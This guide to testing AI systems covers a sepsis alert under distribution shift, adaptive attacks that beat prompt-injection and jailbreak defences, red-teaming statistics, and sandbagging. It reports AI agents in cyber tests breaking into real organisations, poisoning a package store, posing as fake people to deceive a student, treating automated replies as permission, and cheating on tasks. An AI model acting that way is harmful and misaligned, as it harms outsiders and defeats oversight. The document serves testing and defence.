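|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alert missed 67% of the sepsis cases, fired for 18% of all stays and was right 12% of the time. If clinicians had re-examined a patient every time the score passed the threshold, they would have evaluated 109 patients for each one they found who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

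Doctors gave timely antibiotics to about 60% of the patients whom the alert missed, so a missed alert often did no harm. The alert's benefit depends on the patients whom doctors were slow to treat, and it flagged 183 of those. That is 7% of all 2,552 cases, not 7% of the patients whose diagnosis a clinician had missed, as MedCity News (2021) reported. Roughly 870 patients got their antibiotics late, so the alert flagged about a fifth of them. That is better than press accounts suggested, but still poor for a tool that also produced more than 6,000 false alarms.

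Epic replied that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also said that the threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases. It could not have raised the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe the first version's coefficients (the weights it gives to each piece of information) as static. Local tuning could therefore change when the alert fired but probably not how the model ranked patients.

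Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Wong and colleagues hadn't measured deaths, so the two results don't contradict each other. An alert that ranks patients badly might still save lives by making staff more watchful.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. Epic used billing codes to identify cases and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model developed this way learns to predict which cases doctors will recognise and when they will recognise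 them.

A later Michigan study measured the effect of that timing in 77,000 adult patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole stay. That figure fell to 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

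*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Of 7,183 alerts, 550 (7.6%) came within six hours before sepsis began. When the researchers counted sepsis at any time in the hospital stay, 31% of the alerts were right. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Comparisons between sepsis alerts should therefore use results measured over the same time window.

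*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations in which the AUROC of the Epic sepsis model's first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences between hospitals explain some of this variation. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several other illnesses.

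### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different definition of sepsis and a different type of model, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying that the new definition, an international consensus known as Sepsis-3, did not exist when the company developed its first model.

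*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had retrained the updated model and switched it on. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the alert caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
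|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alert catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its figures held up fairly well. The new version beat the old one at every site. It did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers used only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test for signs of sepsis). The alerts were live during the study, so they may have influenced when doctors ordered those tests and which patients met the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues think this effect was small, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't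 change after the switch.

The differences between the sites still matter to a buyer. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, its alert would have caught fewer than 60% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but sepsis was less than a third as common there as at Oregon, so its alerts were right less often.

The exclusions make the alert look better than a nurse using it would find it. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting all of them as missed would reduce the alert's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

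Dutta and colleagues tested the new version on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024, with scores hidden from staff. The same scores for the same patients gave AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three official definitions of sepsis, so a vendor could truthfully advertise any of these figures.

Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University Hospital, performed strongly in an external validation at several sites, but *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, describes such results as uncommon.

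### Planning the test

A buyer can run much the same test before relying on a system. The buyer first lists how the new setting will differ from the one where the developer worked. Nurses, laboratory managers and records staff are usually the people who know these differences, and few of them will have spoken to the vendor. Differences between departments belong on the list too. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services within one hospital and found that lactate was the only measurement consistently associated with sepsis in all of them.

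The tester then collects real records that contain each change, or simulates the change on saved records. The table gives examples for a sepsis alert.

| Expected change | Real records to collect | Simulation on saved records |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis is rarer | A hospital with a lower rate | Recalculate the share of correct alarms with the formula above |
| The laboratory is slower | A hospital with a slow laboratory | Delay every blood result by two hours and rerun the alert |
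| More patients have cancer | A cancer ward | Rerun the alert on the cancer patients alone |
| Doctors treat suspected sepsis sooner | Records from after the change | Difficult, because nobody knows which patients doctors would have treated sooner |

Real records are better when they exist, because they contain differences nobody thought to list. The best source is usually a silent run at the buyer's own site, like the one at Mass General Brigham. If sepsis is rare, the run takes months, and a small hospital may never collect enough cases for a precise result.

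Before anyone sees results, the buyer should write down how much performance loss is acceptable. For the sepsis alert, this might be "at least 75% of cases caught at every hospital, with no more than ten alarms per case". Otherwise, a hospital that has already paid for the software could easily decide that 70% is good enough. The buyer should also record whether staff may adjust the threshold at each site before the test, and what happens if the alert fails the test.

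The report should give the result for the group of patients or sites where the model performs worst as well as the average, because the average can be higher than the result for most of the patients who have the condition. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the overall AUROC at Mass General Brigham was 0.89, but it was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 4,328 of the 5,832 sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher largely because about two-thirds of the encounters were patients whom the emergency department sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, and the model could easily distinguish most of them from the seriously ill. The result also varied with where patients were when the model scored them. For sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

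The worst group will look bad partly by chance. If an alert's true detection rate is 80% at each of ten hospitals, and each hospital contributes 50 cases, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 71%. Testers should therefore report the number of cases for each group and collect more from the worst group before concluding that the alert fails there.

### When someone is trying to cause the failure

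Conditions at a new hospital differ by accident, whereas an attacker deliberately looks for inputs on which a system fails. Average performance on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to performance under attack. Researchers first learned this with image classifiers. Tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, can make a classifier mistake one object for another, and researchers have published many defences against such changes since the mid-2010s.

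The early defences mostly failed because their inventors had tested them only against weak attacks, or fixed ones that ignored the defence. The remedy was adaptive testing, in which the tester knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, note that almost no defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

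Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences that leading conferences had recently accepted. Almost all had passed their inventors' own adaptive tests, and every inventor claimed that the defence would work even against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Tramèr's team got past all 13 and reduced the classifiers' accuracy well below the published figures. Most of the defended models did no better than undefended ones. The inventors of 12 defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

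Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random, but they reported every defence they had chosen. Their attacks needed no new techniques. Many inventors had tested their defence by reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. No single attack would have beaten all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of test.

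The old habit returned with language models, as many developers tested their defences against fixed lists of known malicious prompts or ran a standard attack program without adapting it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of these defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document for the model to read. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities and companies, and Carlini and Tramèr both worked on the 2020 study.

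The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. The originally reported rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences, but Nasr and colleagues exceeded 90% against most of the 12.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
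| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Runs a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

Attack success rates can depend heavily on the type of test. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate on a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attack in the same setting reached 96%. Knowing the defence also helped attackers against MELON. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. A defence that depends on secrecy will weaken once someone publishes or leaks its design.

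Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of tasks and defences, an automated attack succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison isn't like-for-like because hundreds of people took part, but a popular product will also face that many attackers.

The success rates can't be compared across defences, because Nasr and colleagues kept each inventor's own test where they could. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and didn't measure how much each attack used. A defence that a determined expert can beat may still stop a casual attacker, and Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are useful for this. A vendor whose filter blocks 98% of a published list of attacks can honestly report that figure. But to claim that the filter resists attack, the vendor needs to show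 that capable people failed to beat it even though they had read its design, had plenty of time and changed their approach when something didn't work.

### When a simulated stress predicts real failure

Simulation works best when the tester knows exactly how a change will affect the model. For example, simple arithmetic shows how much the share of alarms that are correct will fall where illness is rarer. A hospital could also have predicted the problem with Epic's first-hour scores by counting how many sepsis patients in its old records had no blood count in time.

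Performance is harder to predict when people react to the system. Doctors may order tests sooner because of a live alert, and records from before the alert don't include that reaction. A silent run has the same limitation because doctors don't see the alert, although its records are otherwise realistic. Conditions can also change together, so an alert that works with either slower laboratories or sicker patients may fail in a hospital that has both.

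Stress tests can't simulate changes that nobody expects. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that sepsis alerts spiked across 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. A stress test in 2019 could have included a bad flu season, which might have given some warning, but it probably wouldn't have included COVID-19.

A simulation can also make a system look worse than it is. If a tester raises one blood result and leaves the others unchanged, the record may describe a patient who couldn't exist, and a wrong score for that patient doesn't matter. A clinician should review a sample of the altered records before the test.

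The tester should check the simulation against at least one real site. If the simulation predicted that sensitivity would fall by 4 percentage points and it fell by 15 at the real hospital, the simulation has left out something important, and the tester shouldn't use it to approve the alert for hospitals where nobody has collected data.

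## How to red-team a model or agent

The adaptive attacks on published defences worked because capable people studied each defence and changed their approach when it failed. Red-teaming applies the same method to a product that people use or will soon use. The target may be a chatbot or an agent, which is a model connected to tools that let it, for example, send emails, run code or make payments. An agent under test can harm people who never agreed to take part, and several agents did in 2026.

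### The steps

Take an invented example, a pharmacy's agent that answers customers, reads incoming emails, looks up prescriptions and issues refunds. A red-team exercise on it would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the adversary, including skill, money, time and access. Here it might be a fraudster with an ordinary account and a week to spare, who can also email the pharmacy.
2. Define failure so that a stranger could recognise it. "The agent shows one customer's prescription to another, or refunds an order that doesn't exist" is usable, whereas "the agent behaves unsafely" isn't.
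3. Choose testers who resemble the adversary or know what the adversary would want.
4. Fix the hours, the number of attempts and the computing budget, and decide whether testers stop at the first success.
5. Agree what is out of bounds, such as real customers' records, the live payment system, the pharmacy's staff and anything that belongs to someone else.
6. Record every attempt, including the failures, with the exact build, the settings, the full exchange and each action the agent took.
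7. Grade the attempts against the written definition of failure, and have people check a sample of the grades.
8. Fix what failed and test again.

Sometimes the danger comes from the model rather than from an outsider. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its safeguards had to cover both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself. To check for unauthorised action, testers build situations in which overstepping would help the model finish its task and watch what it does, rather than playing an attacker.

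Records matter because a score may not show how a model earned it. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking tasks with clear rules and an intended solution. The Decoder reports that all five cheated, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. A tester who kept only the scores might have counted forbidden shortcuts as skill or missed the rule-breaking altogether.

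To get a flaw fixed, a red-teamer has to report it to the right people in enough detail. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the location and how the person reached the model (website, programming interface or another company's product), but most of the forms collect only the model's name. Someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers must usually report it to each one separately. The paper's proposed form, also called FLARE-AI, is meant to send one report to many recipients.

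The second round of testing should repeat the attacks that worked, try new ones aimed at the fix, and check that the product still answers harmless requests, since a filter that blocks everything would pass any red-team test. Anthropic (2026) rebuilt one of the incidents described below as a simulation and ran newer models through it. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

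### Experts, contests and automated attackers

| | Domain experts | Public contest | Automated attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High per hour, and few people qualify | Low per attempt, but organisers need a platform, judges and prize money | Mostly computing, and cheap to repeat on each new version |
| Coverage | Deep on a few topics | Many styles of attack, on scenarios the organisers wrote | Thousands of variations, often on known ideas |
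| Realism | Close to a skilled attacker, and experts can judge whether an answer would work | Close to a crowd of motivated strangers, though the prize rules steer them | Close to an attacker with good software and a budget |

AISI's staff test leading developers' safeguards by attacking them as experts would. They look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records how long each one took. It compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took 10 minutes of an expert's time to jailbreak, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second required a new attack and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort.

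AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a yes-or-no result would have shown no progress. Measuring how long experts took to find one showed a lot of progress in biology but much less elsewhere, and some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, since a user can cheaply remove their training to refuse. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours would take a novice far longer, and AISI warns that getting a model to comply doesn't show that its answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

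In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The number of hours an expert needs to break a system is a weaker measure of its safety once a program can do the same work, so test reports from 2026 onwards should give the cost of the cheapest attack, whether by an expert or a program.

The largest public contest with a detailed account ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes how almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools, so no real money or medical records were at risk. Contestants could type to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read, such as a document. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than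 62,000 succeeded. The prizes totalled $171,800, or about 10 cents per attempt and less than $3 per success, not counting the organisers' other costs.

Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. Testers of the pharmacy's agent should therefore spend much of their time on instructions hidden in its incoming emails. Zou and colleagues also found that more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

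In a later contest, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to plant hidden instructions without the user noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by a team from Gray Swan AI, Meta and other organisations, reports that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic had both invited testers and the public red-team its constitutional classifiers, which are filters trained on examples generated from written rules about what to block. The 183 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a more usable version for a week, through eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic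 reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats over an estimated 3,700 hours. Four passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

Those 3,700 hours can't be compared with AISI's seven, because a crowd's hours include beginners and people who gave up early. Contests are better at finding attacks the staff would not have thought of, while experts are better at estimating what a determined professional would need. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to these filters, credits red-teamers recruited through the bug-bounty company HackerOne as well as AISI, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI. Using several kinds of tester seems right for a product with many users.

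Automated attackers did worse than the crowd in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, but they are the only practical way to check every new version of a product. Researchers also measure how good AI models are at red-teaming. *AIRTBench* (2025), for example, gives them 70 security challenges, each with a hidden flag that shows whether the attack worked.

### What an attack success rate means

An attack success rate depends on what the tester counts as an attempt. The 2025 contest alone supports three very different figures:

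| What counts as one attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Each attack submitted | About 3.4% |
| Each session between a contestant and an agent | 12.7% |
| Each forbidden behaviour on each model, after everyone has tried | 100% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure and a critic the last. The number of tries connects them. If one try succeeds with probability *q* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is:

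1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

With *q* at 3.4%, this gives about 29% after 10 tries and 97% after 100. For the most resistant model in the 2026 contest, with *q* at 0.5%, it gives 39% after 100 tries and more than 99% after 1,000. These are only rough guides, because attackers learn and so real tries aren't independent. Zou and colleagues measured the effect directly by replaying a selected set of successful attacks against 19 models. One query per behaviour succeeded on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries succeeded on nearly all of them for most models.

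A low attack success rate can make a system look safer than it is. Anthropic's public test had four complete passes in 300,000 chats, or about one in 75,000, but one person had a jailbreak that worked on all eight levels and could have shared it with everyone else.

The grader also makes mistakes. Nobody can read 1.8 million attempts, so an AI model usually does the first grading. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and that the grader recognises 90% of real successes but also wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes. It will report 90 + 198 = 288 successes, a rate of 2.9% when the truth is 1%. If people check a random sample of grades and estimate both error rates, the tester can correct the figure:

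true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01

Here *s* is the share of real successes that the grader recognises and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. When real successes are rare, a small *f* does more damage than a low *s*.

In the 2025 contest, AI systems made the first judgements and government experts heard appeals. Contestants have no reason to appeal when a grader accepts a failed attack, so appeals correct only wrongful rejections. Zou and colleagues applied a stricter AI judge before reusing the attacks.

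The definition of a successful attack can also change the success rate. The grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) list the topics a full answer would cover and require an answer to cover a minimum number of them. With a lower minimum, more answers would count as failures of the filter. Testers should therefore publish the minimum with the rate.

### No failures, and rare failures

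The limit of about 1% after 300 refusals in 300 random requests is an example of the rule of three. If each request fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest plausible *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last line uses the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. For *n* = 300 the rule gives 1%, and the exact answer is 0.99%.

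The same reasoning gives the chance of meeting a rare failure. If a failure has a 0.1% chance per try, the chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 tries is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 63%

If a failure occurs about once in 1,000 uses, a team that runs 1,000 tries has more than a one-in-three chance of missing it, although a product with a million uses a day would produce it about 1,000 times a day. The team needs about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

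Some failures that matter are much rarer. Anthropic's first review of its cyber evaluations found break-ins to real systems in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those six runs had been independent, a batch of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including a break-in. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, so they were probably not independent, and the chance was probably lower.

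Both calculations assume that the tries are a random sample of the situations that matter, but red-teamers pick the inputs most likely to cause trouble, build on whatever nearly worked, copy each other and stop when they succeed. Their success rate also depends on when they test. OpenAI's o3 model joined the 2025 contest late, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it, presumably because contestants had improved by then.

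To estimate how often a model or agent fails in ordinary use, the tester should sample real requests at random. If none of n requests fails, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. To measure resistance to an adversary, the tester should report how much skill, time and money the first successful attack took or, if none succeeded, how much the testers used.

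### Why a comparison model helps

In AISI's simulation of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (corrupting software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because the rate probably depends on how tempting the scenario is. But GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Under the same conditions, GPT-6 Astra was more than four times as likely to overstep as its predecessor, which is evidence that something got worse between the two.

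The comparison also needs enough runs. Judging from the rounded percentages, each model probably had 48 runs, with 14 attacks by GPT-6 Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the 95% intervals are about 18% to 43% for GPT-6 Astra and 2% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. GPT-5.5's zero would be compatible with a rate of up to 6%, so it would not show that GPT-5.5 was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

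Models can differ in ways that a single rate doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the older models never did. It sometimes took an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and it says that signs that the test was simulated may have affected the model's behaviour.

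A different test can reverse the ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another simulation, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The result depends on whether the test measures how often a model misbehaves over a broad range of work or how it behaves in a scenario modelled on a past incident. An auditor should run both kinds of test and include the same older model in each.

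A comparison model can also make a flawed test informative. In AISI's simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error had started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The error weakens any claim about how the two newer models would do from outside the network. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures show that the rest of the network was still hard.

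### Is it "security theater"?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined public accounts of red-teaming exercises and surveyed the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, what the testers examined, who the testers were, what resources they had, and what the developer did with the results. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be useful but argue that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. A buyer learns almost nothing from the claim "we red-teamed the model", because it can describe either an afternoon with a few employees or months of specialist work.

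Defenders of red-teaming reply that it finds real faults, which developers then fix. One example is CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent. Another is the rise in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak in AISI's tests, from 10 minutes to seven hours. AISI attributes the rise partly to extra layers of defence and partly to developers working harder to find and repair these jailbreaks, which includes some red-teaming.

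The reply answers the charge for exercises like AISI's, but not for a bare statement that red-teaming took place. Red-teaming also covers only the topics that someone attacked, and AISI's results show that a strong defence in biology is little evidence of a strong defence in other subjects. A reader of any such claim can ask how much effort the first failure took, what kind of person found it, and what result would have delayed the release. If the developer can't answer the last question, the exercise was probably theatre, however skilled the testers were.

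### When the test itself does harm

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

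| Model | What it did outside the test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of software for the Python language. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
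| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated parties' accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task |

The same contractor built all four tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) identifies it as Irregular and reports that OpenAI's models had also reached the public internet from a misconfigured Irregular test. None of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems the model was allowed to attack.

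Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew that reading and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about harm. Both explanations matter for how to run tests. The open connection made the harm possible, and Anthropic says proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but the models' conduct determined how bad the harm became.

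Anthropic's first search of its records also missed the fourth incident. The company had relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and staff found the missing set only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

AISI's incident came from tests in which it deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later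 agents found and used.

In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the project's maintainer. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with him in public, and a second fake account backed it up. Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion, until he ran the code in isolation and confirmed that it was malicious. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but a student and a maintainer spent time fending off a government test, and AISI admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

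AISI gives several causes. The agents pursued a hard goal persistently, an error in some prompts led them to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI says that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems out of scope, but a list of systems doesn't obviously cover emailing a stranger. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff stopped everything within about an hour. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was most surprised by the lack of any network restriction, but found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the missing filters.

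### Containment to require

An auditor who commissions or reviews tests of a capable agent should ask for evidence of each of these before the first run:

- The network is closed by default, and someone has tried to reach the outside from inside the test and failed. Testers can copy the tools the agent needs into the test beforehand.
- Fictional companies have names and web addresses that can't belong to anyone real. The domain endings reserved for testing, such as ".test", exist for this.
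- The test contains no working passwords, payment details or accounts. Mythos 5 tried to use credentials for online payment services.
- The instructions list what the agent may touch and say that everything else is forbidden, including contact with people.
- A person has solved the task by the permitted route, and the agent has a way to give up.
- Any request for permission goes to a person or gets an automatic "no".
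- Separate runs can't leave messages or accounts for each other.
- Someone, or a program with the power to stop the run, watches the agent's actions as they happen.
- A written plan says who stops the test, who informs the people affected and how soon.

Instructions alone won't keep an agent within scope. When AISI rewrote its prompt for GPT-6 Astra to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. A monitor also shouldn't rely on the agent's own explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads models' written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the same behaviour reliably.

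Real attackers have the internet, so a sealed test sometimes understates what a model can do. But AISI ran the simulated company network with the internet off, and the two newest models still broke in every time they finished a run. AISI now intends to justify internet access case by case rather than allow it by default. Where a test needs a live connection, an allowlist of a few download sites, monitored in real time, would probably supply most of the realism.

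An auditor should check containment again for every new test, even when the organisation running it has already had an incident. The setup error in AISI's simulated company network came months after AISI had promised tighter controls. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router fault let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. Internet access was off, so the fault affected only AISI's results.

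## How to test a model that may behave differently when tested

A red team that finds nothing may simply have been unlucky, and the rule of three allows for that. But the rule also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A clean result can therefore mislead for three other reasons:

- Too little elicitation. Elicitation is the effort testers spend to draw out the most a model can do before they conclude that it can't do something. A model that fails a hacking task at first may succeed with better tools, more attempts or a worked example.
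- Evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If this changes the model's behaviour, the result says little about ordinary use.
- Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model might answer hacking questions wrongly if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail a regulator's test.

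More effort usually solves the first problem, but it may not solve the other two, because a model that recognises one test may well recognise many more.

### Scores that are too low for innocent reasons

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, trained several models on one correct solution to a task and then retested them on that task. Two models that had not been deliberately underperforming each gained 10 percentage points, one on difficult science questions and the other on reasoning puzzles. A single example is unlikely to teach a model much science or reasoning, so these models probably had the ability already.

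Prompts also affect scores, and testers can't easily predict how. The auditors in the same experiment tried 16 standing instructions, some of them Bible verses, and found that apparently irrelevant prompts could raise a faultless model's score.

Elicitation can also overestimate a model's ability. After training on one game of noughts and crosses, most models scored close to 100%. Their opponent always played the same moves, so they only had to repeat the example. Testers who train a model to draw out its ability should check that they haven't just taught it the answers.

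### How often models recognise a test

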